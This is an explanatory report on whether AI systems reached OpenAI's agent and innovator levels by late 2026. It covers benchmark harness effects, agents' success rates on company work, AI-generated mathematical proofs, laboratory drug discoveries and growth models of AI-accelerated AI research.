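ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

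| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when the settings match. The Provider Adapter is also cheaper, probably because the model doesn't have to work out the same things again. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

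Other models show the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%, though this is a vendor's result for its own product.

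A reader could conclude from the Standard score that Astra struggles in unfamiliar settings, or from the Provider Adapter score that it has mastered them. The Provider Adapter score is the better guide for Level 3 because its setup is closer to what users normally get. The Standard harness is better for comparing models.

ARC-AGI-3 can no longer distinguish the leading systems. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These results are good evidence that agents can learn the rules of a new environment by acting in it. They are weak evidence that agents can handle several days of work, since the games are short and closed, and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize does not treat Astra's score as proof of AGI.

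### Results on companies' own work

"Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", published by OpenAI on November 18, 2026, gives figures on the company's own research work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

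The 25% figure is a reason not to treat all coding as one field. Agents can do very well on a self-contained programming task and still fail in a large, live system whose details are mostly known only to the people who built it.

The agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research would be around two hours, compared with a work week on METR's tasks. OpenAI had little reason to make its agents look worse than they are, since *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company is trying to build an automated AI researcher. The comparison over time is less certain, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks. If so, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement.

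The gap looks even wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate that their METR horizon would have been 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one in Google's (about nine minutes). Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

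The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, well above the four to ten hours that METR's ratios suggest for Astra. With the lower figures, the gap to OpenAI's data is still a factor of 20 to 50.

Critics of Naam's comparison point out that some of the tasks may be impossible, which matters most at high success rates. If one task in six can't be done as assigned, no agent or person could finish more than 83% of them. To reach 80% overall, an agent would have to succeed at 96% of the tasks that can be done, and it might manage that only on very short ones. The 46% figure is less sensitive to this problem, so it is a better guide to how agents do on real work.

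Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

METR's November tests gave similar results. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and designing a useful evaluation is hard for people too. But weaker results on work that needs judgment are unsurprising, since reinforcement learning depends on reliable grading.

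### Have agents reached Level 3?

The case that current systems have reached Level 3 starts from OpenAI's wording, which sets no success rate and doesn't require an agent to be good at every kind of work. Agents can now operate ordinary computer programs, learn unfamiliar environments quickly, and finish some software jobs that would take a person a week. Mollick judged in September that the best models could reliably do weeks of work with proper guidance and a good harness. Needing guidance doesn't disqualify them, since human contractors also need it and still act for their clients.

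The case for a narrower placement is that an agent acting for someone should save that person work. If half the jobs fail and the user can't tell which half, the user has to check them all. Agents do best at saving work in software, where tests catch many of the failures, but even there a MiniMax vice president rated coding as only close to L3 in April 2026. In other fields, most of the evidence comes from tasks that take minutes or hours, and agents often do worse than people.

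Running an agent again helps less if it fails some tasks every time. If each try had an independent 50% chance of success, three tries would give at least one success 88% of the time. But an agent that behaved as GPT-5 did would always succeed at a third of the tasks, always fail at a third and succeed half the time on the rest. Three tries would raise its success rate only from 50% to about 63%.

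As of December 2026, agents have reached Level 3 for self-contained software jobs whose results are easy to check, but probably not for office work or research in general.

The placement could change soon. If Astra's 80% horizon was between four and ten hours at its release in September 2026, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best agents will be able to finish four out of five 24-hour software jobs sometime between January and June 2027. METR has found similar rates of growth in other fields, though horizons in some of them are much shorter.

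## Judging Level 4: what invention requires

A system can meet the short wording of OpenAI's Level 4, AI that "can aid in invention", even if people do all the inventing. The fuller wording, AI that comes up with new innovations, requires the system to supply the new idea.

Current systems easily meet the short wording of Level 4. In mathematics, the strongest systems also meet the fuller wording, at least when people have posed the problem. The evidence from laboratory science is thinner, and models still seem poor at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing.

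### The parts of an invention

An inventor has to choose a problem, produce an idea, test it and recognize whether the result matters. A system could be very good at one of these and useless at another.

A good problem is unsolved, worth solving and within reach. A literature search can show that nobody has solved it. Judging whether it is worth solving takes some sense of what people would do with the answer, and judging whether it is within reach takes a feel for the available methods.

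The idea must be new, but most inventions combine known things in a way nobody had tried, so a model trained on much of the literature in every field starts with an advantage. Some researchers require more. To pass the Lovelace Test, which the AGI Society includes in its list of proposed tests, a system must originate something its designers can't explain through its design. This is an odd standard for today's models because their designers can't fully explain even their ordinary answers.

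Testing may take minutes or years. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, while a drug has to be tested in cells, animals and patients.

Recognizing a result is a separate skill from producing it. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because he saw something interesting in a spoiled culture plate that another bacteriologist might have washed.

Long research also requires memory and learning. A researcher in the tenth month of a project knows which approaches failed and why. A model's internal settings normally stay fixed while it works, so it can draw on earlier work only through the text in its context and any notes its harness keeps. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said that models' memory and continuous learning were still insufficient, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent,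 said that people didn't know how to achieve long-term memory or continual learning, or whether it was possible.

Developers can partly work around this by dividing the job. In August 2026, Anthropic said its staff had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which together wrote 31 million tokens, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). That is about half a million tokens per subagent, so none had to keep track of the whole effort. The method suits a problem that splits into parts and takes days, but it is much less clear that it would work for a two-year project in which each experiment depends on the results of the last.

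### What AI and people did in the proofs of 2026

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was still awaiting outside scrutiny in early September. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach the solution, and also points to the human research that came before it and the controversy that followed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

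People contributed less to the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on October 6 among 722 papers on 372 open problems. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless a whole class of hard problems also has fast algorithms. OpenAI said that an internal model produced the results, almost all with a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

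Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years, read the paper that night. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the codes specialists would have expected. She added that it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. A computer has checked every step of the proof in the language Lean, but Aaronson thought that no person yet understood it or almost any of the other proofs.

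On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the pure form of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee objects that OpenAI didn't properly credit the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans' *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

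The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of these results, but a person contributed much more to the idea. Alpöge, who announced the proof on November 20, had already worked out with Claude how to combine two different ideas in a simpler setting. He then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the hypothesis itself. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." So both contributed to the central idea. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the Clay Institute has not decided who should get the prize because its rules predate AI.

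The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is more than people have ever written in the language. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through Lean's core checker and a second, independently written checker. He found no errors, as reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Explaining the proof takes longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with AI help, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

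On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page proof about invariant subspaces, with Claude as the signed author. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed part of the space into itself, excluding trivial cases. An internal model found an operator that maps no such part into itself, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

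These results came from more than one user and more than one company's model. On November 23, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. OpenAI released its own proof hours later, as Herbst (2026) recounts in *167 Years, Then a Week*.

### How new the ideas are

Some of the October proofs combine known methods. One shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that the zeta paper proves a new sieve but describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. They quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. Yet they rate the result's significance as unprecedented,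 so it would be strange to say that it was not an innovation.

The mathematician Roman Sauer sometimes replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory, and he used this trick in a paper on curvature. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the trick and the paper appear in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A human mathematician who applied a technique to such different problems would certainly get credit for the idea.

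The Unique Games proof went further by constructing a new mathematical object. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". On this evidence, AI has met Level 4's requirement for new ideas, at least in mathematics.

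### How much it has solved

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), from December 2, has the widest count. It ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, then checks which ones mathematicians now consider resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for one year was four.

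The number of mentions measures a problem's fame, which is only loosely related to its depth. But famous problems have usually resisted many attempts, so the ranking shouldn't favor easy ones. A bigger complication is that the 32 are not all inventions by AI alone. As djbinder says of the recent solutions generally, some came from AI and others from people with heavy AI assistance.

Counterexamples, which can be found by searching for a case that disproves a conjecture, make up a minority of AI's results, though some people suspected they were the majority. Among the top 300 problems, they accounted for a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's October release, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results (21%).

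The October release also shows roughly how often AI fails. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results are a success rate of 9%. OpenAI counted only 63% of the results as full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. By October 10, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The cost per success was still low. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. A university pays far more than that for a year of a mathematician's time.

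### Why proofs suit AI

One wrong step in a mathematical proof can invalidate everything after it. Checking a new proof by hand can take months or years, as Anthropic noted when describing its work on a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean does this checking automatically. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted. People then have to read only the final statement. For the October result on the zeta function, the paper is 199 pages and the formal statement is nine lines.

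Automatic proof checking makes an unreliable inventor useful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the proof checker's kernel rejects the failures without anyone reading them. A person refereeing all 300 manuscripts at one a month would need 25 years.

Checking also makes very long arguments possible. Lean immediately flags a step that fails, so an agent can try another, and the agent can safely build on every step that passes. Developers can use the same checks to grade attempts in training.

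Epoch AI has collected unsolved problems for which a program can test any proposed answer without a proof checker. One is to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nobody knows how to build one, but a computer could check a candidate in moments.

The weak point of a machine-checked proof is the formal statement. A checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had checked the meaning of the statements in the October proofs, and only 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. For the Riemann proof, Rubinstein published the five formal theorems and explained why they amount to the hypothesis and its generalization.

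DeMillo and Lipton are two computer scientists who have criticized formal verification since 1979. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), they argue that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticized and generalized it and absorbed it into their work. They think machine checking can't replace this process. They call the October release "industrial pollution" because human attention is scarce, and hundreds of unreadable proofs make it harder to find the ones that matter.

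DeMillo and Lipton's complaint about readability is fair, and Moshkovitz had the same one. But it is about how much mathematicians gain from a proof, while Level 4 requires only that a system can come up with something new. A proof can be new before people understand it, just as a drug can cure people before anyone knows how it works. Machines, at least, are already using the October proofs, since four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function. DeMillo and Lipton are more persuasive about the last part of invention, recognizing what matters, which a proof checker can't do.

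### Who chooses the problem

In all these cases people supplied the problems, and in most they had also explained why the problems were important. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes the new way of working with some irony. A user finds an open problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to publish, gives Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra a link to it, adds some encouragement and waits an hour or two. The prompt therefore already includes the mathematician's judgment that the problem is worth working on.

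Stating a problem well can take work, and a model that receives a well-stated problem skips that part of the research. Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, some of them ambiguous or unclear. Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and AI systems have since worked through many of them.

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis, a former mathematician, describes a theorem he considers his second-best result, although it is "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. The achievement was finding the concepts that made the proof easy. Nobody could state the theorem before those concepts existed, so it could not have been on a list of open problems. Counting solved problems therefore misses this kind of invention.

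Claude made a modest choice of its own in August. Staff had asked it to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and it instead made progress on a related question that it could answer. Anthropic also reports that Claude volunteered to write up the findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Changing a question you can't answer is a normal part of research, but a person had chosen the starting point, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians then worked out how the results related to earlier work.

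Models can rank problems too. Language models produced ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) by comparing problems in pairs and judging which was more important. ProofAtlas says that the list is not an expert consensus. Since the models have read what mathematicians write about these problems, they may largely be repeating human opinion. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI instead relied on mathematicians to judge how significant its unsolved problems are.

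Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, told Fortune (2026) that understanding comes down to knowing what to ask. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, made a similar point at the Beijing summit in January, where he said future models would need more "taste".

### Codes, cells and drugs

Cryptography is the practical field nearest to pure mathematics. Lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, protects secrets with problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The proofs are machine-checked.

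The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than what computer scientists usually call efficient but much faster than exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical exponential method needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps and a typical quasi-polynomial one about 2¹⁰⁰. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack doesn't break the US standards, but the panel expected the attack to improve. The model produced an innovation under any reasonable definition, but people worked out what it meant for systems in use.

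Biology has no proof checker. In May 2025, FutureHouse, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, described a system of agents called Robin that looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People chose the disease. Robin read the literature, proposed getting cells at the back of the eye to clear away more waste, and suggested drugs to test. People did the laboratory work, and Robin analyzed the data and proposed the next experiments. Robin selected ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that made cells in the laboratory clear away more waste.

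Researchers at Google and Yale University reported a narrower success in October 2025. They wanted a drug that would make tumors more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. Their model, C2S-Scale, simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and identified silmitasertib, which nobody had reported to have this effect. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug combined with a low dose of interferon increased the markers that immune cells detect by about 50%.

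In both cases, AI supplied an idea that an experiment supported. The experiments used cells, and many drugs that work in cells fail later, so it is still unknown whether either drug would help patients with these diseases. Both systems are also over a year old, so they provide little evidence about the limits of current ones. But even a system that thinks faster would face the main obstacle, which is testing drugs in people. A model working on mathematics can discard 99 failed attempts in an afternoon, but 99 failed drug trials would take decades and could harm people.

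### Research on AI, and the judgment of ideas

AI research falls between mathematics and biology, since computers can run the experiments but many goals are hard to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in August 2026, describes AI agents at Anthropic doing alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

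This is the best evidence so far that AI can invent outside mathematics and closely related fields. The paper's title includes a condition, "well-characterized". The failures were measurable, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try another. Part of the agent's advantage may have come from how many methods it could test. The results also came from small models, and methods that work on those sometimes fail on larger ones.

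Choosing between ideas before anyone has tested them is harder. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. They estimated that people would agree with those labels 77% of the time, so even experts find many of these choices difficult.

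With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20, so the best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it, which could be bad luck.

*TASTE* covers one field and one kind of choice, so it can't show that models lack judgment everywhere, but its results fit the rest of the evidence. The agents at Anthropic did well when they had a score to improve, while the models in *TASTE* did badly when they had to predict which idea was better without one. If a system can easily test every idea, poor judgment only wastes some computing time, but a laboratory that can afford only three experiments a year needs someone who can choose them well.

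### Whether Level 3 has to come first

A system can meet the fuller wording of Level 4 in mathematics without having reached Level 3 in general. OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of computing each, and most started from one prompt. The model didn't have to use anyone's email, spend money or deal with colleagues, and a failed attempt did no damage. In the same month, OpenAI's agents completed only a quarter of the company's own coding tasks for serving models to users. Manheim's 2024 objection that OpenAI's levels have no necessary order has turned out to be right in this respect.

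Some mathematical work does look like Level 3. OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, or more than three and a half days. If "several days" refers to elapsed time, they met that part of the Level 3 description while also producing an innovation. But a proof search is easier to sustain than most long jobs, because the problem stays the same and a checker catches mistakes. Success at it doesn't imply that an agent could plan a product launch over the same period.

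The order of the levels matters more in laboratory science. A system that did a chemist's whole job would have to order materials, book instruments, notice a contaminated sample and keep an experiment going for weeks, all of which are Level 3 abilities. Robin didn't need them because people ran the experiments. An AI scientist that relies on people in this way could meet the fuller wording of Level 4, since it supplies the ideas, but it could work only as fast as they do.

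### What each wording implies for current systems

The table applies both wordings to the fields in which there is evidence.

| Field | Aids in invention | Comes up with innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Yes | Yes, on problems that people have posed |
| Cryptography | Yes | Yes, for theoretical results that a computer can check |
| AI research with a measurable goal | Yes | Yes, in small models |
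| Biology | Yes | In a few cases, with people choosing the goal and doing the experiments |
| Choosing research directions | Somewhat | Not shown |

Under the short wording, systems reached Level 4 some time ago. Robin and C2S-Scale met it in 2025, but earlier programs had already helped inventors, so it doesn't separate today's systems from much weaker ones.

Under the fuller wording, the best systems are at Level 4 in mathematics. The largest results came from internal models. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra solved ten open problems before the model's release, for about $2,000 in total. Released models can also solve some open problems, as Anderson describes.

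OpenAI's wording doesn't say how many fields a system must innovate in, or whether it must find its own problems. A strict reader could require innovation in several fields and also require the system to find its own problems, because a human inventor who only answered other people's questions would be doing only part of the job. No current system has publicly met that standard. The fuller wording doesn't require it, though, and a system that proved the Unique Games Conjecture would have come up with something new even though a person had asked the question.

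## What reaching Level 4 would imply

A system that can invent can also invent better ways to build AI. Each improved system might then speed up work on the next, and AI could advance much faster than it has with people doing the research.

AI already speeds up AI research at Anthropic, where progress is roughly twice as fast as it was. Nobody knows yet whether the speed-up will keep growing, which depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find and how much computing power it takes to test them. In other fields, faster invention would probably leave a growing backlog of results to check and problems to fix. Level 5 requires different abilities, and AI has so far shown only some of them, in very small businesses.

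### The feedback argument

The argument has four steps.

1. A system at Level 4 comes up with new ideas, including ideas for building AI.
2. Developers use those ideas to build a more capable system.
3. The more capable system has better ideas, or has them sooner.
4. Each round therefore takes less time than the last, and progress speeds up.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones, and if the difficulty grows faster than the system's ability, progress slows even though each system is better than the one before. Most of the disagreement about Level 4 is over this step.

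At the Shanghai Forum, Xue said that an L4 model has new ideas "just like human researchers" and uses them to develop the next model. He said that coding had already passed a "self-recursive threshold" at the end of 2025 and had been improving faster since then as a result. He expected the same effect in office work within one to two years, at least for tasks that people do entirely online.

Evidence for Xue's claim about coding would need to show that models are improving faster than before, that AI's own work is the cause, and that the speed-up grows as the models improve. The last condition distinguishes a feedback loop from a one-time gain, such as a company doubling its speed by adopting AI agents and then staying at that speed. Xue offered no figures for any of the three.

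Xue's view of the industry also doesn't fit his argument well. A strong feedback loop should help the leading companies pull away, but he said that Chinese models were closing the gap and that perhaps seven to nine companies would end up leading. This doesn't refute his argument, because companies that are behind can copy published methods.

### Whether the loop has started

The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.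 The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

These figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

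The evidence is against Xue on the date. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic reached a similar view in its August 2026 risk report, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed its models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued. Anthropic also reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, as quoted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). If AI led so little of the work in February, it is unlikely to have been driving progress two months earlier. MiniMax's experience may have been different, but Xue himself named Anthropic as one of the two leaders.

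There is little evidence on whether the speed-up is growing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists estimates from the autumn of 2026 that rise from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then about 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the usual name for the feedback loop.) The later estimates include newer models, and the differences are small compared with METR's range, so the rise may only reflect better data.

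Much of AI's contribution so far has also been labor rather than invention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as from 2021 to 2025. OpenAI reports that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote in August 2026, and that people decided which ideas to pursue. Agents can therefore double the pace of research by doing Level 3 work for people who have the ideas. A Level 4 system would add to that speedup by supplying its own ideas.

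### A simple growth model

Let A be the capability of an AI system on a fixed stock of computing power, and suppose that AI does all the research. The simplest model of the feedback is

growth rate of A = c × Aᵏ

where the growth rate is the proportional increase per month, c is a constant, and k combines two opposing effects. A more capable system does research faster, which raises k, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, which lowers it.

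Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2ᵏ, so the next doubling takes 2⁻ᵏ times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| k | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.3 | 6 months | 7.4 months | 9.1 months | 182 months |

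Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times as capable on this measure. They take just under three years if k is 0.2 and about 15 years if k is −0.3. The first doubling takes equally long in both cases, so no one could tell them apart by measuring only that doubling.

With k at 0.2, the formula also implies infinite capability after about 46 months. That can't happen, so k must fall at some point as the possible improvements run out, and the practical question is how many doublings happen before it does.

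Capability could grow a lot even if k is negative. With k at −0.3, it doubles five times in the first four years, a 32-fold increase. People who deny that there will be an "intelligence explosion" may still expect very large changes.

### Estimates of research returns

Economists usually measure the returns to research with a number called r, which is how many times a technology doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI supplies research effort in proportion to its capability, r determines k. Total effort E then grows at a relative rate of A ÷ E. Since A is proportional to Eʳ, that rate is proportional to A to the power 1 − 1/r. So

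k = 1 − 1/r

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the table's two examples, r is 1.25 and about 0.77.

Researchers at Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil, published estimates of r for several kinds of software in 2024. Their estimates were about 1.44 for computer vision and about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, which would make k about 0.3 and −0.2, respectively. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of r = 1, even though both fields are mature and have good records.

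In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the one before, and at 3.6 only 0.6 times as long. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

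The central estimates slightly favor acceleration, but they are based on data from human researchers, whose computing power was usually growing. If AI researchers had a fixed amount of computing power, their returns could be lower.

### Computing power and experiments

Coming up with an idea for a better model is easy compared with testing it, which can take thousands of chips for weeks. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as agents remove other bottlenecks. According to ChinaTalk, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that US companies might have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones and put a huge amount of it into research. He said his own team used most of its compute just to meet delivery requirements. His team had capable researchers, so more ideas alone would not have closed that gap.

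*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the company's overall rate of progress. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. AI speeds up only the methods, so they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to speed up about four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

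Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

The square-root rule is also an assumption, and it matters more as AI improves. An alternative assumption is that 30% of a research project's time goes to waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up.

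| Speed-up of labor | Overall speed-up under the square-root rule | Overall speed-up if 30% of the time is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 3.3 times |

At today's estimated speed-up, the two assumptions give almost the same answer, so we can't tell from Anthropic's current results which is right. With much better AI, one implies an explosion and the other a modest, permanent improvement.

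In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used spending data from four AI companies to estimate whether labor could replace compute in AI research. They found that it largely could in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This is useful evidence because METR saw internal data, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A year is also too short to rule out the limit in the last column, which only becomes obvious after AI has improved a great deal.

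If compute becomes the constraint, judging ideas in advance will matter more, and *TASTE* found little evidence that models can do that.

### Three forecasts and their reasons

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions, while OpenAI says it would work under human supervision. The company says it has already met its earlier goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Going from intern to researcher is therefore roughly the step from Level 3 to Level 4. That step is large, since in the six months before the September post, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

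The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In November 2026, he wrote that AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers, and that it would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

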